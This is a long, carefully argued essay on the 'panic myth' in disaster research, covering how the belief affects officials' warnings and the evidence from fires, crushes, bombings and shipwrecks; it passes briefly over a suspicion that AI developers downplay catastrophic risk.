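# The Panic Myth and Officials' Reluctance to Issue Frightening Warnings

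## What the panic myth is and how it bears on warnings

The panic myth is the belief that people told of serious danger will commonly panic. It is the best known of the disaster myths, which are widely held beliefs about behaviour in disasters that research contradicts (another is that looting is widespread). Sociologists who study disasters have argued against it since the 1950s. They worry much about its effect on warnings, because an official who expects panic has a reason to withhold bad news.

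Suppose an official learns one evening that the dam above her town may fail, and she expects people to trample one another on the way out if she warns them. Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) explain in *Images of Disaster Behavior* that, by the reasoning of someone who thinks the public cannot handle a threat rationally, the right time to warn is the last minute, when the harm from the panic and the harm from the disaster would be about equal. To such an official, an earlier warning seems certain to cause panic over a disaster that may not happen.

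This reasoning compares expected harms, which is a reasonable way to decide. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 500 people will die if the dam breaks without warning, that a warning would save them all, and that the official is sure a warning will set off a stampede that kills 60. She should then keep quiet until the chance of failure passes 12 percent (60 divided by 500). Now suppose she puts the chance of that stampede at one in a hundred. The expected deaths from warning fall from 60 to 0.6, and she should speak up once the chance of failure passes roughly one in 800. Her guess about the crowd has changed the threshold a hundredfold, and she may never have examined it. The calculation also makes delay look better than it is, because a last-minute warning saves fewer people than one given hours ahead. A late warning may even cause the panic she feared, since panic, where it does occur,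 tends to involve a sudden threat and an escape route that is closing.

### Fear, flight and panic

The word "panic" has many meanings in ordinary speech. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, sorted the scholarly uses into two groups. Some writers mean extreme and groundless fear, a sense that goes back to the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly terrify people when nothing threatened them. Others mean flight in which people set aside everyday social norms, even the strongest, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, from the international fire service association CTIF, collects several definitions from fire researchers. One, by Keating, requires four elements together: hope of escape while the means of escape dwindle, contagion, aggressive concern for one's own safety, and irrational responses.

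For warnings, panic is best defined by behaviour, as flight driven by acute fear in which people drop their ordinary regard for others. Mass panic is panic by many people at once in the same place. This definition does not require judging who was irrational. That is an advantage, because researchers who reconstruct emergencies from the point of view of the people inside them usually find that the behaviour made sense given what those people could see.

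A person can flee in terror without panicking. Suppose a fire in a restaurant kitchen spreads to the curtains, and a terrified man at a nearby table grabs his daughter and runs for the street, shouting at the other diners to get out. He knocks over a chair and leaves his coat behind. This isn't panic, because the danger is real, running is the best thing he can do, and he takes his daughter with him. It would be panic if he left her at the table and threw other diners aside to reach the door first.

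Quarantelli and Dynes make the same distinction. Panic and ordinary flight both take people away from danger, but in ordinary flight people continue to act as parents, friends and neighbours. They cite a study of a sudden flood evacuation in Denver in 1965, in which 92 percent of family members left together. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, makes a similar point about the people who ran from the falling towers of the World Trade Center. Running from a collapsing skyscraper hardly seems excessive, even though they looked panic-stricken on television. Mawson (2005) goes further and treats flight itself as partly a social act. In the fairly rare cases where groups do flee, people run towards what is familiar to them as well as away from the threat, and the familiar place is not always safe.

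Whether people call an action "panic" also tends to depend on how it turns out. Fire Adapted Network, a group concerned with wildfire, gives the example of someone who drives towards the flames to rescue another person. People call the driver a hero if the rescue works, but say the driver panicked if somebody dies. Clarke finds that survivors who use the word are usually describing how frightened they felt. A survivor's statement that "everyone panicked" is therefore weak evidence of panic unless we also know what people did.

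How rare panic appears depends partly on how narrowly it is defined. An official responsible for people living below a dam may worry that ten thousand of them will jam the only bridge, even if families stay together as they leave. This concern needs a separate term, overreaction, which means doing more than the danger calls for, whether or not anyone panics. Before 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the new date and fail, Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, worried that Americans would rush to withdraw their money from banks, as Clarke recounts. Such withdrawals could empty a bank even if customers queued calmly. Research showing that people rarely trample one another does not establish how often they overreact.

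Underreaction, the opposite error, is doing less or acting later than the danger calls for. Both terms describe people's protective action, which is anything a person does to avoid harm, such as leaving, sheltering or wearing a mask. Reactions should be judged by what people could have known at the time. Someone who stays put as a hurricane approaches may have underreacted even if it veers away.

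Disaster researchers think underreaction is a much more common problem than panic. A standard case is Hurricane Carla, which hit the Gulf coast of the United States in 1961. More than half a million people left coastal Texas and Louisiana, by far the largest evacuation in recent American history at the time. But although 52 percent of the population had more than four days' warning, Quarantelli and Dynes report that about 35 percent of residents stayed in their own homes and another 22 percent stayed in their communities, mostly with friends and relatives. Those last two figures combined don't measure underreaction, because moving to a relative's sturdier house nearby can be a sensible protective action. Still, so many people would not have stayed if the public had been on the verge of wild flight.

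Staying put does not mean that people freeze. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, lists paralysis as a myth separate from panic. People who get a warning mostly carry on with what they were doing while they decide whether to believe it and whether it applies to them. He agrees with the official that nearly everyone in serious danger will be afraid. If the research is correct, her mistake is to assume that frightened people will panic.

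### Where the belief enters a warning

Several steps, usually taken by different people, lie between a hazard and the public's response. A forecaster, an engineer or a laboratory has information about the hazard. An official guesses how the public will react to it. Someone then decides whether to issue a warning, when, to whom and in what words. People who receive the message compare it with what they can see and what their neighbours think, and then act or fail to act. Afterwards, officials draw some lesson for next time.

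Mileti and Peek (2000), who write about warnings of nuclear power plant emergencies, divide a warning system into detection, emergency management and public response. Officials' assumption that the public will panic is part of emergency management. It is easy to overlook because officials can make it without ever writing it down, whereas river gauges and broadcasts leave records.

Officials who expect people to panic tend to stay silent or soften the warning, choosing wording, timing or an audience that makes the danger seem smaller than they believe it is. People who think the danger is small then do little about it. Officials' belief that the public will overreact can therefore cause it to underreact. Fire Adapted Network says that people, as a result, do not get timely information that could help them choose the safest course.

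Experience is a poor check on an official's guess that people will panic. An official who says nothing never finds out how people would have taken the full truth, and one who softens the message and then sees a calm town can conclude that the softening prevented panic. News coverage can also strengthen her belief that the public panics. In the 1970s a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious report of an accident at a nuclear plant that had sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. Rosengren and his colleagues then surveyed the population. According to Quarantelli's summary, they found that fewer than 10 percent of the audience had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1 percent had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

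### Who has studied this, and how

Research on behaviour in disasters goes back at least to Samuel Prince's study of the 1917 munitions ship explosion in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia. The bombing of cities in the Second World War prompted much larger studies, including American surveys of German and Japanese cities. Clarke notes that the survey researchers recorded a great deal of terror but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

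Fear of another war turned these scattered studies into a field. In the 1950s, US agencies that had to plan for atomic attack paid for research on peacetime disasters to learn how civilians would behave. Some of this work assumed from the start that panic was a problem. According to *Historical Context*, a chapter on the field's origins, a University of Maryland group set out to develop "methods for the prevention of panic". The most influential teams came from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago, which surveyed people after tornadoes, plane crashes and a California earthquake between 1950 and 1954.

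*The NORC Research on the Arkansas Tornado* describes their largest single field study, which they carried out after a tornado in 1952. The team asked a random sample of residents about looting. Fifty-eight percent had heard that looters had stolen other people's property, but only 9 percent said that their own household had lost anything they even suspected looters of taking, and a third of those were unsure whether the wind had taken it instead. The researchers could verify two major thefts, of a cash register and a piano. Much of the case against disaster myths rests on asking people what happened to them, separately from what they have heard, and then checking.

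E. L. Quarantelli, who wrote or co-wrote much of this literature, began on the NORC team. The Disaster Research Center's *E.L. Quarantelli* dates his first fieldwork to 1949. In 1963 he founded the center with Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas at Ohio State University, and it later moved to the University of Delaware. Its teams travel to earthquakes, floods, explosions and toxic spills and interview the people involved. By 1971 they had questioned more than 3,000 members of organisations that responded to disasters, and by 1993 the center counted over 535 field studies.

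Fire researchers work on a smaller scale, often a single building, and use survivors' accounts to reconstruct who moved, when, and towards which exit. *Panic Behavior in Fire Situations* explains that they began studying panic because people generally assume it causes deaths and injuries beyond those caused by the fire itself. British crowd psychologists came to the subject later. They have interviewed survivors of emergencies and run simulated evacuations, and are particularly interested in why strangers help one another.

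These methods can miss panic, because researchers mostly arrive afterwards and depend on memory, few survivors will volunteer that they pushed someone over, and the people who died cannot give their accounts. But survivors also readily call orderly behaviour "panic", so a careless interviewer could easily overestimate how common it was.

### Two claims that need different evidence

The literature on the panic myth claims that panic is rare and that the belief in panic has weakened warnings, and it often makes the two claims together.

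Testing the claim that panic is rare requires observations of what people did across many emergencies, including the confined, fast-moving ones where panic is most likely. The evidence is extensive but weaker than confident summaries of it suggest. Quarantelli wrote to Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic. This is a very experienced researcher's judgment of an archive he helped to build, not a measured rate, and Clarke says that without a full survey of disasters no statistical evidence exists. The archive also consists mainly of disasters that strike whole communities, and Quarantelli himself thinks the conditions for panic are more likely in a nightclub or hotel fire. The claim is still credible because people with different methods and no stake in his archive, such as the wartime bombing surveyors and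 Rosengren's Swedish team, reached much the same conclusion.

Showing that the belief in panic has weakened warnings requires evidence about officials, rather than about crowds. Panic might be very rare, and officials might know it but stay silent for other reasons, or they might fully expect panic and warn people anyway. When Quarantelli and Dynes describe the official who waits for the last minute, they are explaining what the belief implies for anyone who holds it. Finding out whether real officials have acted on it requires minutes, messages, testimony and inquiries that show what they knew, expected and said, and why. The same holds for the more recent suspicion that governments and AI developers try to avoid frightening people by playing down catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause or enable harm on the scale of a major disaster or worse.

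When an organization says it withheld information to prevent panic, that may not be its only or real reason. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, representatives of the utility failed to tell the public, and even government officials, how serious the situation was. Clarke quotes their explanation that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". This is about as direct as evidence of motive gets, but a company with a damaged reactor has several other reasons to say little, and preventing panic is a more acceptable reason to give than protecting the company.

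## The conditions under which people panic

If panic is rare, it is probably because it requires several conditions that seldom occur together. Quarantelli listed these conditions in 1954 from the Chicago team's fieldwork and revised the list into the late 1970s. He called panic flight nonsocial and nonrational. According to Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, Quarantelli later distinguished nonsocial from antisocial behaviour. A man who knocks a stranger over because he has stopped noticing her is behaving nonsocially, whereas hitting her to take her place on the stairs would be antisocial.

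### Trapped, powerless and alone

Suppose a hotel guest opens her door at night and finds smoke in the corridor. According to Quarantelli, she is likely to panic only if she believes that she may be trapped, that she can do nothing about the danger, and that nobody will help her.

The "may" is important because panic requires some hope of escape, together with a fear that the chance is about to disappear. If the stairs are plainly clear, she will walk down them. If she is certain that there is no way out, she won't panic either, because she sees nowhere to flee. Quarantelli gives the example of people in sunken submarines and collapsed coal mines, who do not panic for this reason.

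A guest who fears she may be trapped can still have something useful to do instead of running, such as packing wet towels along the bottom of the door and signalling from the window. If her husband is in the room, or she hears firefighters on the landing, she also has someone to rely on. Two people who start working on the problem together have kept the tie to each other that people abandon when they panic. Quarantelli required all three beliefs because if any one is missing, some other response becomes more likely.

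*Victim Responses to Disaster*, a set of teaching notes for an American course on the social side of disasters, takes two background conditions from his 1977 version of the list. The first is that the people in danger have no social ties to one another. The second is that they already think of the setting as one where panic happens, as most people think of a fire in a crowded theatre. If the second is right, the panic myth can itself contribute to panic, because someone who expects the rest of the audience to stampede has a reason to try to reach the door before them.

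Quarantelli changed his view on whether panic is irrational. In 1975 he still called panic flight nonrational, meaning that the person thinks only of getting away and does not weigh the alternatives. By 2001 he was citing his own work among the sharp criticisms of the idea that panic is irrational. He writes that, according to the critics, calling panic irrational adds nothing, since the flight makes sense to the person fleeing. He also reports that very few onlookers join in even when panic flight is extreme, which is hard to reconcile with the older idea that panic spreads from person to person. If people flee because of what they believe about exits and help, warnings that give accurate information about both might stop them.

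Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, counts Quarantelli among the supporters of an "entrapment theory", which holds that people flee whenever they believe that they face major danger and that their escape routes are limited or closing. He cites a 1951 study by Tyhurst, who found that only 12 to 25 percent of adults fled when they learned that their apartment building was on fire or that a flash flood was imminent. This finding is a bigger problem for the two-condition theory than for Quarantelli's longer list, which includes being alone as a condition, because a tenant at home with his family does not meet that condition.

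Quarantelli has a harder time explaining why people flee when their escape routes are wide open. Mawson describes seven incidents from the Second World War, collected by the military writer S. L. A. Marshall, in which a line of infantry collapsed and ran even though the soldiers had almost unlimited room to retreat. Each began when one or a few men ran to the rear for a legitimate reason that the others did not know. The sociologist Neil Smelser replied that the sight of running men is itself evidence of danger and of a closing exit, so the onlookers did feel trapped. That may be true, but it lets a researcher infer from the flight that people felt trapped, and then use that feeling to explain the flight.

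The same difficulty arises with the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a nightclub in Kentucky. *Victim Responses to Disaster* reports that the sociologist Norris Johnson studied transcripts of survivors' accounts and concluded that Quarantelli's conditions were absent. Yet in Aguirre's account, exits briefly became blocked, escape routes dwindled as things got worse, and some people pushed, yelled and jumped over tables when locked doors turned them back. Perhaps they didn't feel alone, but unless someone measures that feeling separately from what people did, the list can fit any outcome. It is better treated as a good guide to where panic is most likely than as the strict rule in the teaching notes, which tell students that panic will not occur without these conditions.

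### A bottle, some cones and an exit

In *Non-Adaptive Group Behavior* (1951), the psychologist Alexander Mintz used a glass bottle with a narrow neck to test an alternative to the popular explanation for fatal jams at exits. Many people think these jams happen because terror spreads from a few people to the rest of the crowd, everyone stops thinking, and bodies pile up at the door.

Mintz gave each member of a group of 15 to 21 people a string tied to a cone inside a bottle. The neck was wide enough for only one cone at a time, so if two arrived together they jammed. Water could rise into the bottle from below, and the task was to get the cones out before they got wet. In some sessions each person could win 10 to 25 cents by getting his own cone out in time, or lose up to 10 cents if he failed. In others no money was at stake, and Mintz told the group that he was measuring how well people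 could cooperate. In some sessions he also had accomplices scream and shout to excite the rest.

Serious jams formed in more than half of the sessions with rewards and fines and in none of the sessions without them. The screaming made little difference.

Only a few cents were at stake, so a group can jam an exit without intense fear. Mintz thought the structure of rewards caused the jams. As long as everyone takes turns, each person does well by waiting. Once a few start tugging out of turn, anyone who waits will probably lose, so he tugs too. A weakness of the experiment is that Mintz changed two things at once. The groups without money had also heard that the task was about cooperation, which alone may have made them more orderly. We also can't learn much about the effects of real terror from accomplices shouting in a laboratory. Still, jams formed without contagious fear, and the closest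 Mintz could come to producing such fear did not cause one.

The same reasoning applies to people at a door. Suppose, for illustration, that a hall holds 200 people and has one exit, which lets 50 people a minute through if they take turns. Smoke will make the hall deadly in five minutes. If everyone queues, the last person leaves after four minutes, and nobody gains anything by pushing.

Now suppose the 200 people have only three minutes. A perfect queue gets 150 out and leaves 50 behind. A woman who is 180th in line will die if she keeps her place, so she has nothing to lose by pushing, and it may save her. Each place she gains is one that somebody else loses, so the people ahead of her have a reason to shove back. If the struggle cuts the flow to 30 people a minute, only 90 escape, 60 fewer than by queuing. This could happen even if everyone at the back were calm and well informed.

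A false belief about how much time is left can do as much damage as the smoke. If people have five minutes but think they have three, they may push, and at 30 a minute only 150 will get out. The other 50 will die even though they had time to walk to the door. A manager who spots the fire at the start but says nothing for two minutes, for fear of starting a panic, does similar harm. His delay leaves people only three minutes, so 50 of them now gain by pushing, when nobody would have gained with the full five.

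Crowds also compete when there is no fire. Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, discusses the supper club fire along with two events in Cincinnati, a deadly surge at a concert by The Who in 1979 and a run on the Home State Savings Bank in 1985. He argues that when social order does break down, people turn selfish and aggressive because they have come to believe that civility is no longer required and competition is legitimate, not because they have lost their reason. The concertgoers and the depositors, like the people holding Mintz's strings, wanted something that might run out before their turn came.

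Researchers who reconstruct real fires, though, mostly find that people at the back of a slow exit don't push, even when they think time is short. Incentives alone would lead them to push, so something must be holding them back.

### Why people at the back mostly don't push

Mawson thinks people in danger want above all to be near the people and places they know. He borrows the idea from research on attachment in young children, who run to a parent when something frightens them. In his social attachment model, separation from familiar people is more distressing than physical danger, and their presence makes the danger less frightening. During the bombing of London, for example, children who were with a parent showed no particular signs of distress even after violent scenes, while children separated from their parents by the war showed serious disturbance. How people respond to a threat therefore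 depends on how severe it seems and on who is with them.

| | With familiar people | Alone or among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild danger** | People stay put and draw closer together | People leave in an orderly way and head for home |
| **Severe danger** | People stay close or leave as a group, with occasional flight | Intense flight, which observers often call "mass panic" |

Most disasters strike people at home, among family and neighbours, so under this model panic should be rare. It should appear in the situations at the bottom right of the table, which often include nightclub and theatre fires.

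The best test of the model Mawson describes is Jonathan Sime's study of the 1973 fire at Summerland, a British holiday complex. About 3,000 people were inside and 50 died. Sime used accounts that the police had collected from 500 survivors. Of the people who were apart from their group when the fire began, about half escaped with the whole group, and 73 percent got out with at least one other member. Families would have scattered if panic had dissolved people's ties. Most people also headed for the entrance they knew. In one bar, the 13 people who died had all been with their groups when they learned of the fire, and those groups apparently put off leaving. People there who were apart from their groups left sooner, and none of them was seriously injured. Attachment can thus prevent panic but also lead to deaths by delaying escape.

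The model is less able to explain how strangers behave. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for themselves*, point out that it attributes good behaviour in emergencies to bonds that people already had. They say the same of the normative approach, which they associate with Johnson. In that approach, everyday rules still apply in an emergency, so people fleeing a fire remain courteous and defer to the elderly. Drury and his colleagues propose instead that an emergency can create a bond. A danger that threatens everyone present can lead people to think of themselves as members of a group rather than as individuals. They then care about the others as fellow members, even if they have never met.

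The two explanations lead to different predictions when people who mostly don't know each other face severe danger, such as commuters on an underground train that stops in a tunnel and fills with smoke. Mawson would expect intense flight, perhaps with people competing to get out. Drury and his colleagues would expect the passengers to help one another because they are all in the same danger.

Something close to this happened in July 2005, when bombs exploded on London's transport system. Drury's team studied accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. According to Aguirre's summary, they described a feeling of unity from going through the bombing together, and some took risks to help strangers while they still believed they were in danger. This favours the social identity account for crowds of strangers. The evidence is limited because it depends on survivors' memories of how they felt,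 and because passengers stuck in a tunnel may have had little to compete for.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. A mother at Summerland could feel solidarity with the people beside her and still struggle past them to reach her son, though only the social attachment model predicts that she would. Mawson expects restraint to fail when people are cut off from familiar people, whereas the account by Drury and his colleagues implies that it would fail when people no longer share a common fate, as in the hall with three minutes left, where those near the door can see that they will live and those at the back can see that they may not. We can't tell from the London evidence what happens then.

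### Whether researchers have defined panic away

A sceptic might say that panic is rare only because sociologists define it so narrowly that nothing can qualify. When a crowd runs, they say it had good reason to, and when people push, they call it "competition". Keating's definition requires four elements. If each were present in half of all evacuations, independently of the others, all four would coincide in only one evacuation in sixteen. Johnson's argument is open to the same complaint. He grants that people sometimes become aggressive and selfish in a crowd but declines to call this panic, though it can injure people whatever it is called.

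This is a fair criticism of definitions that depend on whether people were irrational. It has less force against a definition based on behaviour, because researchers could observe people abandoning their children or trampling their neighbours. At least one researcher has reported considerable panic. D. D. Smith happened to be at the Tower of London in July 1974 when a terrorist bomb exploded in a room holding 80 people. Aguirre relates that Smith, who also interviewed survivors, judged that 20 of the 80 acted in panic and another 20 in a confused way. This is one observer's description of a single explosion, and some of the 20 he described as panicking may only have dashed for the door, which groups told their members to stop doing. But it shows that researchers who study disasters do not always report an absence of panic.

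Widening the definition of panic to cover any excessive fear creates a worse problem. Social Science Space's *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID* questions whether anyone could tell that fear is excessive. Nobody knows how great the danger is during an emergency, and hindsight later prevents people from judging fairly what was reasonable at the time. Someone who bought extra food early in the pandemic because he expected to be stuck at home, or expected others to empty the shelves, acted sensibly given his beliefs.

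Evidence gathered under the narrow definition of panic does not settle whether people overreact, but it does address officials' worry that people will trample one another.

Aguirre distinguishes five scholarly usages of "panic":

- panic attacks, a medical condition of individuals
- mass hysteria, in which unexplained symptoms spread through a group, as when uncontrollable laughter spread from schoolchildren to whole villages in Tanganyika in 1962
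- panic flight, the subject of disaster research
- moral panic, in which people demand protection from a category of people they have come to see as dangerous
- a diffuse anxiety across whole societies, such as the fear of contaminated beef in Europe during the mad cow crisis

He guesses that panic flight accounts for 5 percent or less of the scientific literature on panic, and that the two medical usages make up 75 to 80 percent. A finding about one usage is therefore weak evidence about the others.

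Scholars disagree about whether to keep "panic" as a technical term. Quarantelli thought in 2001 that it might disappear from sociology, since other concepts could describe the same behaviour. Aguirre wants to keep it and defines it, roughly, as the spontaneous collective behaviour of people who follow new norms or form new relationships under threat and shortage of time. This definition seems too broad to be useful here, because it would apparently cover strangers who organise themselves to carry the injured out of a building, which is not the behaviour officials fear when they withhold warnings.

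### Simulated panic

Engineers and computer scientists who design exits need to predict how crowds move, and some of them have kept the older idea of panic. The best-known model is a simulation of "escape panic" that Dirk Helbing, Illés Farkas and Tamás Vicsek published in *Nature* in 2000. It treats people somewhat like particles in a gas or a flow of grain. Each simulated person tries to move at a certain speed and is subject to forces from the walls and the people nearby. When everyone tries to go faster, they clog the doorway and leave more slowly. *Fair Transmission of Individual Signals and Formation of Mainstream Information*, a later paper on herd behaviour, summarises the result as showing that panic and stampedes happen easily when people flee fires, collapsing buildings or gas.

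The claim about clogging is mechanical and agrees well with Mintz's bottle experiment. It doesn't depend on anyone behaving irrationally. Aguirre cites a 2020 paper by Wang, who argues that the equations imply no irrational behaviour from fear and that the model could be described without the word "panic".

The dispute is mainly about another part of the model, called herding. Helbing and his colleagues assumed that people in danger let others control their actions and follow the crowd, often with bad results. Aguirre sees this as a return to Gustave Le Bon, the nineteenth-century French writer who thought that people in crowds lose their individuality and ability to reason. He also cites contrary evidence from a controlled experiment by Haghani and Sarvi (2019), in which participants preferred the exits that fewer people were using. Making the evacuation more urgent did not change this preference.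 In a 2016 experiment, people under stress did follow their neighbours more, but only because the crowd was denser and they had more neighbours to follow.

Volunteers in an experiment know they won't burn to death, so these results can't rule out herding in a real fire, but they do put the burden of proof on modellers who assume it. It is uncertain how many do. In 2021 Aguirre found 1,580 documents on computer simulation of building evacuations in a research database, 401 of which mentioned panic. He estimates that probably less than a fifth of the engineering and computing studies still treat panic as irrational. Some crowd modellers share his doubts. *An attempt to distinguish physical and socio-psychological influences on pedestrian bottleneck*, a 2022 study of how people pass through narrow openings, accepts that the irrational, competitive trampling people associate with panic is almost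 never observed.

Others continue in the older tradition. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and panic escape*, a physics paper from 2025, bases its account of fleeing crowds on an experiment with ants. When the ants were alarmed enough, most crowded towards one of two exits even though the other was more available. Haghani and Sarvi found the opposite in people. Ants also cannot read an exit sign or be told which door is clear, so they are a poor guide to how people would respond to a warning.

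Deaths at a doorway are not enough to show that the panic models are right. Aguirre describes "knots" of people who can no longer move, which he thinks may form when someone falls and others stumble over them, or when people hurrying in different directions cross paths. A knot can form without anyone deciding to push or to copy others. People at the edge of the crowd may hardly feel the knot they are helping to form, while those in the middle cannot get out.

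## How people behave in real emergencies

A packed crowd with too few doors is a hard test of the claim that panic is rare. Two of the cases Norris Johnson studied, the 1977 Beverly Hills Supper Club fire and the 1979 concert crush in Cincinnati, involved such crowds. In both, people died near the doors, and officials or reporters blamed panic.

### Two crowds that supposedly panicked

The supper club fire killed 165 people. Most of them were in the Cabaret Room, where, by Clarke's account, roughly 1,200 people had gathered for a show. *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024), a reconstruction of the evacuation, reports that the fire marshal had approved the room for 617. The building had no sprinklers.

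The Cabaret Room had three exits. When staff told the customers to leave, a handful went to the front exit, which led into the rest of the club, but turned back when they met smoke and fire. The others lined up calmly at two side exits that led outdoors. People began screaming, pushing and jumping over tables only after smoke and flames had entered the room. The deaths in the room occurred near the side exits.

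Clarke, drawing on Johnson's research, concludes that few people acted in panic and that panic probably killed nobody. He points out that nobody hit the people ahead with a chair or dragged them aside by the hair. That is a very strict test of panic, since a man can shove a stranger to the floor without a weapon. The order of events is better evidence, because people kept to their queues for as long as the doors seemed to offer a way out and began pushing only when the fire was in the room.

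Staff also behaved in ways that are hard to reconcile with mass panic. Some waiters went back for the customers they had been serving. In a questionnaire that Young cites, 86 percent of respondents said an employee had helped them find the exit they used. The share for the whole crowd was probably lower, because people who got no help were presumably more likely to die and so couldn't respond.

Eleven people died outside a Who concert at Cincinnati's Riverfront Coliseum in 1979. That night, Vale (1979) reported for the Associated Press in *Stampede at concert kills 11* that panicked fans had stampeded their way in. Johnson's *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (1987) tested this using transcripts of interviews with concertgoers and on-duty police, and found that panic did not cause the deaths. As Clarke retells it, about 8,000 people were waiting, and about 25 fell after the doors opened.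 Those nearest formed a human cordon to protect them, but people further back did not know that anyone had fallen and kept pushing until the cordon gave way.

Some witnesses remember the crowd's behavior less favorably. A man quoted in the Associated Press' *Crowd's Savage Surge Kills 11* (1979) said that people could see the pile of bodies and still tried to climb over it to get in. Forty years later, KJRH interviewed a survivor, Matt Wergers, for *11 lives were lost at The Who concert in Cincinnati*. After the crush pressed him and his girlfriend through a glass door, he "slammed a cop" out of the way and ran in because he thought the band had started.

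Neither man was describing panic, since the people they described were trying to get into a concert, not escape danger. But if the first witness was right, some people in the crowd had stopped caring about others, which is much of what officials worry about. Johnson's study is good evidence that the crowd didn't stampede in terror, but it doesn't show that everyone behaved well.

### Accounts from survivors

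Two disasters in one part of the United States could be unusual, but *Everyone for themselves* covers 11 emergencies, including two sinking ships, a hotel fire and the fatal crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989. Drury, Cocking and Reicher interviewed 21 survivors, most of whom they found through newspaper advertisements. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes. Survivors first described what they and others had done, and the interviewer then asked whether they had felt any unity with the crowd.

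The team then compared the 12 people who had clearly felt a strong sense of unity with strangers with the nine who had not. The percentages in the paper convert to these counts:

| | Weak or no unity (9 people) | Strong unity (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw survivors help others | 7 | 10 |
| Number of people they saw get help | 14 | 34 |
| Said that other survivors helped them | 4 | 8 |
| Saw survivors act selfishly towards others | 4 | 4 |
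| Described order and calm | 2 | 5 |
| Spoke of "mass panic" | 5 | 6 |

About half of the survivors in the last row said there had been mass panic, but every one of them also described people giving or receiving help, and most described orderly behaviour. Some said in the same interview that only one or two individuals had panicked, or that people had screamed without losing control of themselves. The researchers conclude that survivors used "panic" as a ready-made word for a frightening event. Across all the interviews, the survivors reported seeing 48 people get help and nine suffer from someone's selfishness.

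One of the most hostile accounts came from a woman at a beach party in Brighton in 2002, where organisers expected 60,000 people and 250,000 came. The emergency services feared a deadly crush when the tide rose, but she saw little danger, and none from the tide. She described people barging past her and said of everyone outside her group of friends, "it was like the others were the enemy". By contrast, 11 of the 12 people who felt strong unity described a danger that everybody shared. We would expect the reverse if fear made people selfish.

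The study was small, and eight of the 21 people had been at events where the disaster they feared didn't happen: the beach party, two evacuations of office towers that no plane hit, and a stranded train. The link between unity and helping could also come partly from memory, because someone who looks back warmly on a crowd may remember more kindness in it.

The team's study of the 2005 London bombings is harder to dismiss, because it drew on many more accounts and the danger was the same for everyone. The bombs killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus, and many passengers waited in dark, smoky tunnels without knowing whether another explosion would follow. But many of the accounts of solidarity had first appeared in the press, so journalists had already selected them.

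An aircraft on fire gives people a clear reason to push, unlike a train stuck in a tunnel. In June 1999 American Airlines Flight 1420 ran off the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, broke open and caught fire, killing 11 of the 145 people aboard. Clarke read more than 30 pages of survivor testimony collected by US accident investigators. Most of those asked about panic said there had been none. One man said that "panic set in", but then described pulling at a hole in the fuselage with several others to widen it, and letting a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him. Another passenger remembered a single-file line with no pushing, in smoke so thick that people could barely see or breathe.

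Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, describe a survey of a representative sample of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile. People who had been more exposed to the disaster were more likely to feel that they shared a common fate with others. Those who felt this identified more with other survivors, and those who identified more gave more support. The survey is better evidence about the aftermath than about the minutes when people were running from the water, but it makes it less likely that the pattern in the 21 interviews was a fluke. Drury, Carter and colleagues also acknowledge that some evacuations have been individualistic and badly coordinated.

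### Two sinking ships

In *Interaction of Natural Survival Instincts and Internalized Social Norms* (2010), Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared two shipwrecks to test whether people behave well only when they have time to. The *Titanic* took two hours and 40 minutes to sink after it struck an iceberg in 1912. The *Lusitania* sank in 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915. The passengers were broadly similar, and about a third of those aboard each ship survived.

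The economists used passenger and crew records to work out which kinds of people survived. On the *Titanic*, women and children had much better odds than men, and first-class passengers did better than third-class. On the *Lusitania*, these advantages mostly disappeared, and fit young adults were the most likely to survive. The economists argue that people first feel an impulse to save themselves, that social norms such as "women and children first" take time to reassert themselves, and that the *Lusitania* sank too quickly for this to happen.

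This method doesn't rely on what survivors chose to say, but it infers how people behaved from who lived. A strong 25-year-old may survive without pushing anybody aside, because he is better at climbing a tilting deck and staying afloat in cold water. The *Lusitania* also listed so badly that the crew struggled to launch the lifeboats, whereas the *Titanic*'s officers had time to enforce the rule about women and children. The difference between the ships could therefore reflect what the crews were able to organise more than how much passengers cared about one another.

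Two ships are also a very small sample. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012), in *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters*, studied 18 shipwrecks involving some 15,000 people. Women generally survived at a lower rate than men, and crew members at a higher rate than passengers, with the *Titanic* an exception. They found no sign that people followed the rule of "women and children first" more on ships that sank slowly. These findings contradict the belief that people always behave nobly in disasters, but they also remove much of the support for time pressure as the explanation.

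It is still plausible that people care less about others when they have very little time to escape. This would fit Alexander Mintz's bottle experiment, in which people jammed the exit once waiting their turn meant losing. But the sinkings of the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania* do not establish it, and people whom an official can warn hours ahead have much more time than the *Lusitania*'s passengers had.

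### Slow to leave

Many of the *Titanic*'s first lifeboats left with empty seats. One explanation for at least some of them is that people did not yet believe the ship would sink, and the deck seemed safer than a small boat on a dark sea. This is simpler than Young's view that the half-empty boats of first-class passengers were a case of elites protecting their own.

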